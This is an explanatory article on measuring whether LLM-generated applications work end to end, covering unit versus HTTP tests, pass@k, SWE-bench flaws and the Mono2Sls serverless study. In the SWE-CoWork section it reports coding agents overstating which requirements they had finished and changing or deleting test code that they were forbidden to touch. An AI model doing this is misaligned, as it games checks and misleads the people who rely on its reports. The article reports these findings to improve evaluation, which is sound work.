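# Measuring whether LLM-generated software works end to end

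## What it means for generated software to work

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a large body of text, including source code, and generates new text in response to requests. In 2021, people typically asked LLMs for a few lines of code, but by 2026 they were asking for whole applications, including the website, database, user accounts and the configuration files needed to deploy them on a server. To find out whether such an application works end to end, someone has to start it, use it as a person or another program would, and check the results. Many published scores measure something narrower, such as whether single functions pass tests, what a scan of the source code finds, or how many features the code contains, so an application can score well on all of these and still fail the first time someone uses it.

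### From a function to a running service

A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, uses the example of `isLeapYear`, which should return true for 2024 and 2000 and false for 1900. A unit test calls one function with a fixed input and compares the result with an expected value. It needs no server and usually no database, and it finishes in a fraction of a second.

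A web service is a program that runs on a server and answers requests from other programs. The requests travel over HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages. Each request has a method, such as GET (fetch), POST (submit) or DELETE, and a path, such as /bookings. It may also carry data. An endpoint is one combination of method and path that the service offers. GET /bookings/17 and GET /bookings/18 go to the same endpoint, which developers write as GET /bookings/{id}.

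The service replies with a three-digit status code and usually some data. Codes in the 200s mean success, codes in the 400s mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean a failure in the server. MDN, a standard reference for web developers, explains each code in *HTTP response status codes*. A service returns 201 when it has created something, 404 when the requested thing does not exist, and 409 when the request conflicts with the server's current state. HTTP does not guarantee that the code is accurate, so a badly written service can return 201 without storing anything.

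An OpenAPI contract is a file that lists the endpoints a programmer needs to know before writing a program that uses the service, along with its data formats, status codes and login method. The OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.1* defines the format, which lets people and programs understand a service without its source code. An evaluator can give the same file to the model as an assignment and to the test writer as a basis for tests. *BACKENDFORGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 56 services whose contracts contain 2,345 endpoints, about 42 per service. It adds a second document in ordinary English, because data formats cannot easily express rules about who owns what or which changes a record may go through.

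Deployment turns source files into a running program that others can reach. It includes installing libraries, starting the database, and setting passwords and network ports. Many evaluators use Docker, a tool that packages a program with its libraries and system files so it should start the same way on different machines. Docker Compose starts several of these packages together.

In a black-box test, a tester sends requests to the running service and examines the replies without reading the source code. This helps when comparing models, because testers can send exactly the same requests to services built with different programming frameworks and databases. An end-to-end test uses the whole running application as a client or user would and checks the outcome.

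Every test also needs an oracle, which is whatever decides if the observed result is correct. For `isLeapYear(1900)`, it is the expected value false. Mughal and Bilal list seven sources that could justify an oracle's verdict: a written specification, a separate program that does the same job, an earlier version of the same program, a person's judgment, the absence of a crash, the current code itself, and what a language model learned in training. The source matters because an oracle derived from the current code accepts everything that code does now, including its bugs. Just over half of the studies in their review used oracles that were not based on a specification. Mughal and Bilal rank the sources on conceptual grounds and did not measure error rates. They also concede that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested reference program.

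### Five questions about one application

An evaluator with a generated application in hand can ask, roughly in order of cost:

1. Is the code well formed? A linter, a program that looks for errors without running the code, gives an answer in seconds.
2. Does it build and start? This takes a deployment.
3. Does it offer the required endpoints? A script can compare the service's list with the contract's.
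4. Does each request have the right effect? HTTP tests create, read and delete data and compare the replies with the contract.
5. Can a user complete the task? A person, a script or an AI agent has to work through the pages in a browser.

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to the next is no. *WebCraftBench* (2026), a benchmark for web applications (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing models), points out that a check of the source code can credit a feature that no user can reach once the application runs. *I-WebGenBench* (2026), which covers interactive scientific web pages, reports build success and interaction rates separately, and gives no interaction rate for models whose projects build too rarely. In the services that Guo and colleagues tested, the models failed more often on behavior than through syntax errors or missing endpoints.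 The behavioral failures were in three areas: checking input, keeping one user's data separate from another's, and keeping records consistent over several requests.

The last step can fail too, even when the server works perfectly. If the booking page sends dates in a format that the server rejects, every HTTP test passes but nobody can book. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) argues that web applications therefore need testing in a browser, which is awkward to automate because labels and layout differ between generated applications. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) handles these differences with a browser agent, an AI model that follows a written list of steps by clicking and typing. Before the agent begins, the evaluation starts the application with Docker Compose and confirms that it is reachable.

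A yes to one of the five questions does not always imply a yes to the ones before it. An application that lets a user finish the task must have started, but a linter may still report errors in it. It may also use endpoints with the wrong names, as long as its own pages call those names. Even a yes to all five questions leaves some properties unchecked. In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) had a model write the Docker files for three existing applications. All three ran, one of them after a version update, and passed end-to-end HTTP checks. But the model left out the network barriers between services and the production set-up for the web pages, which the original developers had included.

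### A booking service with one defect

A hypothetical service for booking meeting rooms has a contract with three endpoints: POST /bookings, GET /bookings/{id} and DELETE /bookings/{id}. Each booking has a room, a start time and an end time. Under the written rule, no room may have two bookings at the same time, and the service must answer a request for a taken slot with 409 and store nothing.

The rule needs a convention for the edges. PostgreSQL's *Range Types*, a page from the manual of a widely used database, happens to use room reservations as its example, and writes each one as a range that includes its start and excludes its end. A booking from 14:00 to 15:00 then leaves the room free at 15:00 sharp, and back-to-back bookings do not clash. The generated service has a function for this comparison, with a unit test (dates omitted for brevity):

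```python
def overlaps(start_a, end_a, start_b, end_b):
    return start_a < end_b and start_b < end_a

def test_overlaps():
    assert overlaps("14:00", "15:00", "14:30", "15:30")
    assert not overlaps("14:00", "15:00", "15:00", "16:00")
```

The `overlaps` function is correct and the test passes, but the code that handles POST requests has a defect. That code uses `overlaps` to compare the new booking with a list that it loaded from the database at start-up and never refreshed. On a fresh deployment the list is empty, so the service finds no clash and accepts two bookings for the same hour.

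A linter reports no errors because every name is defined and every import is used. The start-up check passes because the service builds, starts and answers on its port. The endpoint count is three out of three. The first check to fail is an end-to-end test, which sends the following requests to a freshly deployed copy. The last column shows what the service returns if the test continues after the failure.

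| Step | Request | Expected response | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | POST /bookings (room 123A, 14:00–15:00) | 201, with an id, here 1 | 201, id 1 |
| 2 | GET /bookings/1 | 200, room 123A, 14:00–15:00 | 200, same data |
| 3 | POST /bookings (room 123A, 14:00–15:00) | 409 | **201** |
| 4 | POST /bookings (room 123B, 14:00–15:00) | 201 | 201 |
| 5 | POST /bookings (room 123A, 15:00–16:00) | 201 | 201 |
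| 6 | DELETE /bookings/1 | 204 | 204 |
| 7 | GET /bookings/1 | 404 | 404 |
| 8 | POST /bookings (room 123A, 14:00–15:00) | 201 | 201 |

Step 3 exposes the defect. Steps 4 and 5 are there because a service that refused every booking after the first would pass step 3. Step 8 checks that the deletion freed the room. The faulty service gives the expected answer there even though the booking it should have refused at step 3 still occupies the slot, so a single matching status code is fairly weak evidence that a service works.

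The expected responses come from the contract because HTTP leaves room for choice. According to MDN's *DELETE request method*, a successful deletion may return 200, 202 or 204. Guo and colleagues give an example in which two services are asked to delete something that does not exist, and one reasonably returns 404 while the other reasonably returns 204. If the contract does not specify which code to return, a test that accepts only one of them adds a hidden requirement. Similarly, a service that returned 400 in step 3 would prevent the double booking but fail the test, which is fair only because the contract specifies 409.

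The choice of oracle matters just as much. If a developer or a model wrote the tests by recording what the faulty service does now, step 3 would check for 201 and the whole sequence would pass.

A different model might have used a PostgreSQL exclusion constraint instead of an `overlaps` function. The constraint is a database rule that rejects a second reservation when the room is the same and the times overlap. The unit test above would then have no function to call, but the eight requests would run unchanged.

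### Why tests of single functions became the standard

The field started with functions because the alternative at the time was worse. Evaluators mostly scored generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, often with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared word sequences. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, objected that comparing text cannot recognize the many different programs that do the same job. The paper's own data supported this objection, as incorrect programs often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones.

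Their replacement was HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Each problem gives the model a function's name, its inputs, and a short description. One asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to many published exercises were available. They ran the answers in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps unknown code from damaging the machine.

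After that set-up work, a computer can check the answers without supervision. The tests need almost no resources to run, and another laboratory can repeat them on another model. Chen and colleagues also argued that programmers judge code by whether it passes tests. A room-booking service is harder to test because every attempt needs a deployment, a clean database and a longer script.

HumanEval also popularized the score that most later work uses. A model's answer varies from one attempt to the next, so a single attempt per problem gives a noisy result. Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 answers for each problem, counted the number c that passed all the unit tests, and estimated the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen answers passes:

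pass@k = average over all problems of (1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k))

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers fail. For k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n, so pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt, averaged over the problems. A problem that the model solves in 60 of 200 attempts scores 0.30 on pass@1 and about 0.97 on pass@10, so a score means little without its k. In July 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one answer per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The lower figure is closer to what a user gets, because finding a correct answer among a hundred requires tests that the user usually lacks.

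Whether code passes also depends on how thorough the tests are. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to the same HumanEval problems, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%.

The definition also applies to whole applications, if a study states what it counts as a pass. Guo and colleagues count a service as a pass only if it passes every test. *Vibe Code Bench* counts a user's workflow as a pass if at least 90% of its steps succeed. The booking service gets seven of its eight steps right, or 87.5%, and fails under both rules. If the script had two more routine steps, such as two more GET requests, the service would get nine of ten right and pass under the 90% rule, even though it would still allow double booking.

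## What unit tests on functions and patches leave out

Each HumanEval problem requires only one function, so the tests never check whether two pieces of code work together. An application may have hundreds of functions, most of which depend on other functions, a database or another company's service. If every function passes its unit tests, that is good evidence that each one works under the tested conditions, but much weaker evidence that the application works.

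### How correct functions fail together

Suppose the room-booking service also charges for rooms. One file works out how long a booking lasts, and another works out the fee:

```python
# schedule.py: times are minutes after midnight
def duration(start, end):
    return end - start

def test_duration():
    assert duration(840, 930) == 90

# billing.py: a room costs 20 euros an hour
def fee(duration):
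    return 20 * duration

def test_fee():
    assert fee(1.5) == 30
```

Two functions can each pass their unit tests and still give a wrong result when combined. Suppose `duration` returns the length of a booking in minutes, while `fee` expects hours and charges 20 euros for each. A booking from 14:00 (minute 840) to 15:30 (minute 930) should cost 30 euros, but `fee(duration(840, 930))` returns 1,800. Python raises no error because minutes and hours are both plain numbers, and someone reading either function's file alone would find nothing wrong with it. Only a test that runs the two functions together, called an integration test, can expose the mistake.

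The same thing happens between separate codebases. *CrossSWE* (2026) is a benchmark for coding agents, which are AI models that edit files and run commands by themselves. To pass a task, an agent must change several interdependent repositories, the stores where projects keep their code.

Unit tests can also hide a mismatch. To test a function that needs a network or a database, programmers often replace that dependency with a mock, which returns a preset reply. If the programmer who wrote `fee` tests an invoice function with a mock that returns 1.5 as the duration, that test passes too, because the mock is based on the same mistaken belief that the duration is in hours. A model that writes both the code and the mocks can make the same mistake in both places.

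A mock of an outside service can hide errors in the code that calls it. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), a benchmark built from private company code, includes a task in which the model must fix a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers pay no tax in every case. For each lookup, the code must send the tax service both addresses, the priced items and the product category. If the service rejects an address, the code must report the problem and still issue the invoice. A mock that always returns 20% would let a test of the tax arithmetic pass even if the code never sent the buyer's address.

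The billing code also needs three web addresses from its settings, for the tax service's test system, its live system and a ledger. Unit tests usually supply their own values, so they pass even if the deployed settings lack these addresses. If a developer swaps the test and live addresses, every function is still correct, but the company reports its real sales to a test system.

Unit tests can also miss bugs involving data that persists between requests, such as the stale list in the booking service. The billing task could have another. After a customer pays, the service reports the sale to the tax authority. If it crashes after sending the report but before recording that it did so, it may report the same sale again when it restarts. The sending and recording functions can both pass their tests despite this bug. To catch the duplicate, a tester would have to stop the service between those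 two steps, restart it and check the ledger.

Finally, unit tests can't detect that a feature is missing if nobody wrote a test for it. If a service should let users cancel bookings but both the code and the tests omit cancellation, all the tests can still pass. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, includes "thoroughness criteria" meant to catch subtler omissions. These cover behavior that a programmer could infer from the request and the existing code. For example, when a request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a sibling part, the model has to fix both.

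### Patches to a program that already works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, moved evaluation from single functions to patches, which are sets of changes to existing code. For a time it was the standard test of coding agents. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects and starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project has since resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. Some tests, called fail-to-pass tests, fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others pass before the fix and should still pass afterwards, to catch patches that break other parts of the code. The model solves a problem only if every test passes. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

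Patching an existing program is harder for a model than HumanEval because the patch has to fit into a large codebase. But the program already runs, and its developers have chosen the database, written the configuration and agreed on what each function returns. The patch may also be small. In a sample of 95 SWE-bench Verified issues, the human fix changed about 17 lines on average.

Models differ much more when they build an application from scratch. In March 2026, MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench and 42.7 points apart on *Vibe Code Bench*, where each model builds whole web applications. Opus 4.6 passed 57.6% of the workflows there, so MiniMax M2.5 passed about 15%. This is one pair out of 16 models, and probably a striking one. MiniMax M2.5 was also at a disadvantage because its set-up had no usable browser vision, so it could not look at its own pages as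 Opus 4.6 could. Even so, someone comparing only their SWE-bench scores would have thought the two models nearly equal.

Model scores on FrontierCode similarly spread apart when tasks grow. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3 scored 44.2% and 17.7%, so the gap between them grew from about 10 points to about 28. Task size is only part of the explanation, because Cognition also added 43% more blocking criteria, and a patch that fails any one of them scores zero.

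In September 2026, the best model on Real-SWE, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. The benchmark has only ten tasks, and each model attempted each task eight times, so another ten tasks could easily change the ranking. Chance is a less likely explanation for the low scores across all eight models, though these may partly reflect which ten tasks Specific Labs picked.

### Most tests passed, few assignments finished

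*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark that is closer to a programmer's working day. Its 101 assignments span 101 real repositories and 11 programming languages. The agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues and starts with a brief handoff note. It has to piece together the requirements from colleagues, chat histories and documents, some of which conflict, and then write the code, which is checked with private tests.

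Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, a German report on the benchmark, adds some details. The agent has eight hours, and the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files on average. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. A Russian report, Antipov's *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны* (2026), describes the same rule as meeting every requirement without breaking anything in the existing program. The leading results in November 2026 were:

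| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

Part of the difference between the two columns is arithmetic. If an assignment had ten independent requirements and a model had a 63% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. Real failures cluster, so the true figure should be higher, but a rule that counts only meeting every requirement of a large assignment will give a low number even for fairly competent work.

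A second experiment complicates this explanation. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start, so neither had to ask for them. GPT-6 Astra's share of passed tests rose to almost 79%. In the ten-requirement example, that rise would lift completion from about 1% to about 9%, yet neither model completed more assignments than before. Perhaps most assignments contain at least one requirement that the models cannot implement, no matter how clearly it is explained. Claude Opus 5.5's failures are consistent with this. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed even though the model knew the requirement.

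Opus 5.5's own reports were a poor guide to what it had finished, since 255 of the 826 requirements it listed as done (31%) failed their tests. Cornelißen also notes that agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests. In those cases, an evaluator who relied on the tests left in the repository could have been badly misled. A language model plays the colleagues in this company, and real colleagues might have been more or less helpful, but that would not explain the failures on requirements the agent already had.

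*Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe tested coding agents on integrations with its service and published the results in November 2026. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

Both columns in the SWE-CoWork table count the same tests, so they cannot show what those tests miss. Finding what they miss means reading code that passed. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports such a review for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide which changes enter those projects, reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had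 failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work.

The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree or change their minds, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

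After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. Even allowing for the noise in their decisions, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The gap seemed to grow with newer models, but METR considers that evidence weak, and the trend mostly disappears when the analysis includes only models that were the best of their time.

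The 24-point figure is too pessimistic as a measure of whether software works. Maintainers could reject a patch because it did not fix the issue, because it broke other code, or because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A user would notice the first two problems but might never notice the third. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many patches went from failing the tests to passing them and falling short only on quality.

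The conditions were also artificial. Maintainers had no automatic tests or linters. They ignored missing tests in the patches, which helped the models, but each model had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems and does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

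The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is more than a year old. FrontierCode 2.0 is a more recent test of maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and grading criteria for repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, which means current models still miss many of those criteria. But the tasks are harder than METR's, so comparing the two results gives little evidence about the trend.

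### Tests that reject correct work

Unit tests can also reject correct solutions, which matters just as much for a score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on a benchmark it had helped create. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

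In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to make pylint, a linter for Python, read type annotations when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A model that fixed the problem but named its function something else failed at the import, before the tests could check whether its code worked.

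In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. One problem, drawn from the mathematics library SymPy, is based on a patch that resolved three issues with the same function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so a model could do everything asked and still fail.

These percentages describe problems that were hard for o3, and flawed tests are probably more common among such problems. 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, not counting any flawed problems among those OpenAI did not audit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% were flawed. METR's 31 failed patches covered 27 issues in three projects, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues. That result is compatible with OpenAI's, partly because METR's sample was small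 and partly because a patch can be wrong even when its tests are unfair.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. Given a short excerpt from one issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also recalled details of fixes. Contamination makes unfair tests more misleading, because a model that remembers the original patch can supply a name that the tests require but the problem description doesn't mention, and so can outscore an equally capable model that doesn't remember it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a release of the web framework Django.

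OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. The best scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated search flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which human-supervised AI agents and a separate group of engineers then reviewed. The agents found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249.

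Here too, some tests were too strict, but others were so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named thin tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents' review did so in 4.1%. A score on this benchmark therefore includes both undeserved failures and undeserved passes, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount won't correct it. According to OpenAI, much of this is because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and did not have to allow for other solutions.

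### What unit tests are still good for

Unit tests make it easier to locate a fault than tests of the whole application do. If `test_duration` fails, the fault is almost certainly in one line of one function, or in the test. But when the booking service accepts a double booking, a developer can't tell from that request alone whether the cause is the time comparison, the stale list or the database. Developers can also run thousands of unit tests after every edit, without waiting for a deployment.

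Mocks also let developers test rare failures. A real tax service may only occasionally reject an address or stop responding, and a developer cannot wait for that to happen. With a mock, the developer can simulate the rejection in one line and check that the invoice still goes out.

Unit tests also tend to give the same result each time, which matters when two models' scores are close. Browser agents are less dependable judges. *Vibe Code Bench* compared pairs of evaluators and found that they agreed on 31.8% to 93.6% of steps, depending on the pair. Unit tests are not perfectly stable either. In the original SWE-bench, some could fail on a correct patch because of the operating system or Python version.

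A more basic problem with using unit tests to compare generated applications is that a function in one model's code, such as `overlaps` in the booking service, may not exist in another's. To run the same unit tests on every application, the evaluator would have to specify the functions and their names in advance, and would then be testing the models on someone else's design.

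## Six applications scored by four measures

Tests sent over HTTP avoid this problem. In April 2026, the developers of Mono2Sls, a system that uses LLMs to move older web backends onto Amazon's cloud, used such tests to compare it with several other systems. They also ran three checks that take less work on the same applications: whether the configuration passes a linter, whether the application deploys, and whether it has the right endpoints. Some applications scored almost perfectly on one check and very badly on the next.

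### Converting six backends

A backend is the part of a web application that runs on a server, excluding the pages that users see. The six backends in the study were monoliths, meaning each ran as a single program. The task was to split each one into small functions for Lambda, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs a function whenever a request arrives. Developers call this serverless hosting because they don't manage the servers themselves.

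Other AWS services handle work that a monolith does itself. API Gateway receives each HTTP request and passes it to the right function, DynamoDB stores the data, and Cognito can manage accounts and logins. A configuration file called a template lists these parts and their settings, and AWS creates the application from it.

The smallest backend was a to-do list with 601 lines of code and 6 endpoints, and the largest was an online shop with 3,623 lines and 26 endpoints. Together the six had 76 endpoints, not counting those for registering and logging in. Mono2Sls made these monoliths from serverless AWS reference applications, rewriting each as a single program with its own login code and checking that it behaved like the original. Every application therefore has a working serverless version, but the models may have seen those versions in training, which would make all the scores somewhat too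 high.

Mono2Sls first analyzes the source code without running it to find the endpoints and work out which functions call which. Four AI agents then work in sequence. One plans the new application, one writes the functions, one writes the template, and one checks that the plan, functions and template agree.

The team compared this with a single agent that had the same code analysis and AWS notes, but less detailed instructions and no final check. Both systems ran once with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and once with DeepSeek-V3.2. The team also tested two commercial coding tools, Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6) and Cursor (with Sonnet 4.5). These got only the source code and a short prompt, a procedure taken from *RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026).

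### What each measure requires

The validation pass rate is the share of projects whose template passes two static checks, `sam validate` and cfn-lint. According to AWS, `sam validate` checks that the template is valid JSON or YAML. cfn-lint is a linter that compares the template with AWS's published lists of allowed settings. AWS describes the linter's checking of values as "best effort" because a value may depend on several others, and the linter lets through anything it can't interpret. Neither check examines the functions' code.

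A project must meet three conditions to count toward the deployment success rate. It must build without errors. AWS must then create everything in the template without a rollback, in which it undoes the deployment because part of it failed. Finally, the functions must respond when called, without a failure that affects all of them, such as every request returning status code 502. The team inspected the errors by hand to separate such failures from ordinary bugs, so this measure involves some human judgment.

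API coverage compares the endpoints in the generated application with the 76 required ones. The team reports it as an F1 score, which combines two fractions:

precision = required endpoints generated / all endpoints generated

recall = required endpoints generated / all endpoints required

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An application loses recall when it leaves out required endpoints and precision when it adds others. Giving a required endpoint the wrong path lowers both, because the right path is missing and the wrong one is extra.

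The end-to-end pass rate is the share of tests that pass against the application running on AWS. GPT-5.4, which did none of the conversions, drafted 145 tests from the contracts of the original backends, and experts reviewed them. Of these, 99 core tests create, read, change and delete data, and 22 robustness tests cover edge cases. Another 18 cover login endpoints, which an application using Cognito doesn't need, and 6 cover background jobs, which some of the converted applications don't have. The main score uses only the 121 core and robustness tests.

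### Valid templates that did not deploy

| System | Passed validation | Deployed | API-coverage F1 | End-to-end pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mono2Sls, Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.987 | 66.1% |
| Mono2Sls, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1.000 | 64.5% |
| Single agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.974 | 34.4% |
| Single agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.994 | 34.5% |
| Claude Code | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.889 | 61.2% |
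| Cursor | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.884 | 53.7% |

The single agent passed validation on all six applications with either model, but only three of the six deployed. The failures came from mistakes in the API definition and in the settings for Cognito. A well-formed template can still break AWS's many rules about such settings. According to AWS's *User pool attributes*, for instance, developers can add custom details to user accounts but can't make them compulsory, so Cognito would not support a template that required every customer to give a loyalty-card number. In the online shop, the single agent made the same mistake in the identity settings with both models.

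Other faults appeared when the team removed the code analysis and the planning agent from Mono2Sls. All six templates from this reduced version passed validation, but three applications failed to deploy, each for a different reason.

The bookstore's template didn't set an environment variable that its functions needed. An environment variable is a setting that a program reads when it runs, such as the name of its database table. The linter reads only the template, so it couldn't detect the omission.

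In the coffee shop application, two paths conflicted. API Gateway allows only one variable name at a given position in a path, so a service can't offer both `/orders/{id}` and `/orders/{orderId}/items`. A developer reported the same error on AWS's user forum, in *Can you have multiple dynamic paths in API Gateway*, with a pattern of paths that had worked on Google's cloud.

The airline booking application had its shared libraries in the wrong folder. Lambda functions can share libraries through a zip file called a layer, and AWS's *Packaging your layer content* lists the folders where Lambda looks for them. Python libraries can go in a top-level folder named `python`. The airline's layer had one `python` folder inside another, as in `python/python/requests`, so the functions couldn't find the libraries. Claude Code and Cursor also got the layer folders wrong, in two applications each.

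The team tested seven set-ups, including the reduced version of Mono2Sls, on six applications each. All 42 templates eventually passed validation, though some from the commercial tools needed repairs first. Even so, 13 of the 42 applications failed to deploy. The full Mono2Sls had no deployment failures, probably in part because its last agent compares the template with the code.

Experts repaired the invalid templates from Cursor and Claude Code before the team tried to deploy them, which is why the table seems to show that Cursor deployed more applications than it had valid templates for. The team labels the resulting 4 of 6 "raw", which it defines as output without any fixes, but its description of the procedure contradicts this. The share that these tools would have deployed without help is therefore unknown. It may have been lower, because some of the template errors, such as giving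 a variable a name that AWS reserves, look serious enough to stop a deployment.

### Nearly all the endpoints, about a third of the tests

Claude Code generated all 76 required endpoints, plus 19 extra ones for registering, logging in and looking up the current user. Its precision was 76/95, or 0.80, and its recall was 76/76, or 1. Its F1 score was 2 × 0.80 × 1 / 1.80, or 0.889. The single agent with DeepSeek generated all 76 and only one extra, so its F1 score was 0.994.

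Claude Code's applications passed 61.2% of the tests run on them, compared with 34.5% for the single agent's, even though the single agent had higher API coverage.

The 19 extra endpoints are arguably not a fault. The original backends had their own login endpoints, and Claude Code and Cursor had instructions to preserve all the original functionality. The team calls these endpoints redundant because Cognito could do the same job, but the prompt does not mention Cognito. Much of the reversal in the ranking comes from the team's decision to count login endpoints in the generated applications but not in the required ones. If the team had left them out of both counts, Claude Code's F1 score would have been 1.000.

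The single agent's low pass rate doesn't depend on that decision. The agent provided every required endpoint, but many of them did the wrong thing. The reduced version of Mono2Sls is an even clearer example. It scored a perfect 1.000 for API coverage on the shopping cart but passed only 3 of the 15 tests. It also scored 1.000 on the bookstore, which never deployed, so none of its endpoints could answer a request.

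A low F1 score can still reflect a real problem. In the airline application, the reduced version changed `/customers/{id}/bookings` to `/bookings/customer/{id}` and replaced some POST requests with PUT. A program written for the original service would get errors from both changes, even if the code behind the new endpoints worked correctly.

The team also subtracts the test pass rate from the F1 score for API coverage, and reports a gap of about 65 points for the single agent with DeepSeek and about 33 for Mono2Sls with Sonnet. These gaps are hard to interpret because F1 counts endpoints and the pass rate counts tests. A few extra login endpoints would also narrow the gap without improving the application.

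### Applications that never started

The single agent's 34.5% covers only the three applications that deployed. The next table shows how many tests passed on each application, calculated from the published percentages. In that table, Mono2Sls ran with Sonnet and the single agent ran with DeepSeek.

| Application | Tests | Mono2Sls | Claude Code | Cursor | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To-do list | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | not deployed |
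| Shopping cart | 15 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Bookstore | 16 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coffee shop | 21 | 16 | 21 | 21 | not deployed |
| Airline booking | 24 | 12 | 21 | 11 | 9 |
| Online shop | 29 | 16 | 6 | 8 | not deployed |
| Total | 121 | 80 | 74 | 65 | 19 |

The single agent passed 19 of the 55 tests on the applications it deployed, or 34.5%. The team marks the other 66 tests as not applicable. If they count as failures, the pass rate is 19 of 121, or 15.7%. For the single agent with Sonnet, counting the tests marked not applicable as failures lowers the pass rate from 34.4% (21 of 61) to 17.4% (21 of 121).

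Someone who wants an application that works without repairs should look at the 15.7%, because an application that won't start is useless to them. The 34.5% is more relevant to a developer who can fix a deployment and wants to know how good the underlying code is. But it is comparable only with results on the same three applications, since the three that deployed may have been easier or harder than the rest.

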